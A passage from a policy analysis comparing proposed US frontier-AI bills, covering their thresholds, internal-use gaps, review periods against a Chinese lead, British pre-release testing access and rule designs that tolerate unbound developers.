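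The FRONTIER Act would also exempt some well-funded developers from needing a licensed verifier. The requirement would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that had spent $12 billion but earned $1 billion would be exempt, although its model might be as dangerous as any on the market. The bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, even the emergency power would not cover it.

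Warner's bill avoids this problem by defining a covered model by its abilities. A model would be covered if it performed well on seriously dangerous tasks, or if someone could modify it to do so, however little computing power went into it. But a developer may not know whether its model is covered until somebody has tested it. The bill would have a federal board choose the tests. Without a cheap version of them, many small developers would have to guess whether their models are covered.

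Internal use is another gap. The waiting periods in Warner's and Gottheimer's bills depend on a release, so a company could use a model for its own research indefinitely without triggering a waiting period. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders, but it would also regulate internal use. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and report any catastrophic risks that arise, and the commerce secretary could stop internal use in an emergency.

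Because of this gap, the leader loses less from a waiting period. During the 60 days, it could use the finished model to help build the next one, so it would not necessarily fall behind in research even if a rival reached customers first. But the company would then be using a powerful model that nobody outside had tested, and the breach of Hugging Face showed that such a model can get out.

### How much time a national rule buys

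The government estimates that two Chinese models are behind American models, GLM-5.2 by about four months and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro by about eight, which suggests an American lead of very roughly 120 to 240 days.

The longest review in Gottheimer's bill is 60 days. An American leader could complete it and still release its model two to six months before a comparable Chinese one. On these estimates, a short review would not by itself give China the lead, though it might if the gap narrowed. A close American rival that was not bound by the rule would be a more immediate threat to the leader.

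The leader would lose much more if each review also delayed work on its next model. Two 60-day delays in a year would set it back 120 days, enough to erase a four-month lead. Letting developers continue their research during the review prevents these delays from adding up, but the danger from internal use remains.

If American developers all have good safeguards, the same gap gives hospitals and software makers time to repair their systems, preferably with the help of the new American model. A longer review can leave them less time. Suppose a hospital needs 90 days with the new model to repair its systems, and a comparable unguarded model will appear 120 days after the review begins. If the review takes 30 days, the hospital finishes just in time. If it takes 60 days, the hospital still has 30 days of work left when the unguarded model appears. With a gap of 240 days, the hospital would finish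 well before then in both cases. A regulator could avoid the problem by letting hospitals and software makers use the model under supervision during the review, much as Anthropic first offered Mythos to a restricted group.

### Britain's access to American models

Several governments could test the same model and catch more of its dangers than one would alone. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that tests AI models, but it tests American models under voluntary agreements, so it can't insist on access.

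In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the American government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official told Politico the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

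In practice, the institute's access had been less consistent. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Mythos 5.1 came out before the White House's request became public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was following that request or made its own decision.

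In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute was already examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about the new arrangement but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume the arrangement would last.

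The American government was reasonably concerned that a model that finds flaws in American systems could do harm if it leaked from a foreign laboratory. But if the two governments take turns testing, the Americans could use all of a 30-day review, and the British would have no time to test the model if the developer released it the next day. The governments could instead test at the same time in a secure facility and share what they find.

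Britain could pass a law requiring companies to give its testers access to any model they sell there. The American government might then forbid companies to comply, as its export order on Fable 5 suggests it could. British customers would lose the model, while the danger from its use elsewhere would remain.

### Designs that can tolerate an absent developer

Company audits are nearly as useful when one developer is not bound, because they do not delay anyone's release. The unbound developer saves the cost of an audit but gains no time. The published reports and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act do not delay releases either. Audits still make the bound developers' own models less likely to cause accidents, if those developers fix the problems auditors find.

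A short review with a firm deadline can also work if the bound developers are far enough ahead. Warner's 21 days would leave the leader in the example 24 days ahead of its unbound rival. Gottheimer's 30 days would leave it 15 days ahead, but the full 60 would put it behind. An open-ended review is harder to defend when an unbound rival is close, because the leader can't tell how much of its lead it will lose.

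An order that stops one company's model does little against misuse if people can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the commerce secretary stop several American developers that posed the same danger, but not a foreign developer whose model people had already downloaded. But if the danger is that a particular model will escape human control, stopping that model helps whatever other developers do.

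Lawmakers can also bind more developers by applying the rule to sales instead of a company's location, as the state laws already do. Suppose the leader in the example earns 60% of its revenue in the United States. If its rival can skip the review only for sales abroad, the leader keeps its 45-day lead at home, worth about $193 million. It still loses the other $129 million, compared with $321 million if its rival could skip the review everywhere.

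For the cases that remain, a law could let the regulator end the leader's wait early once a comparable model was on the market. In the example, the leader would release on day 45 instead of day 60, and the testers would finish their work afterwards. This resembles a marginal-risk clause, except that the two models would be compared by the regulator, which has no sales at stake, rather than by the developer. The regulator should shorten only the wait and leave the leader's safeguards in place. In the earlier example of harm to users, those safeguards prevent harm to 90 of the leader's customers, however careless its rival is.
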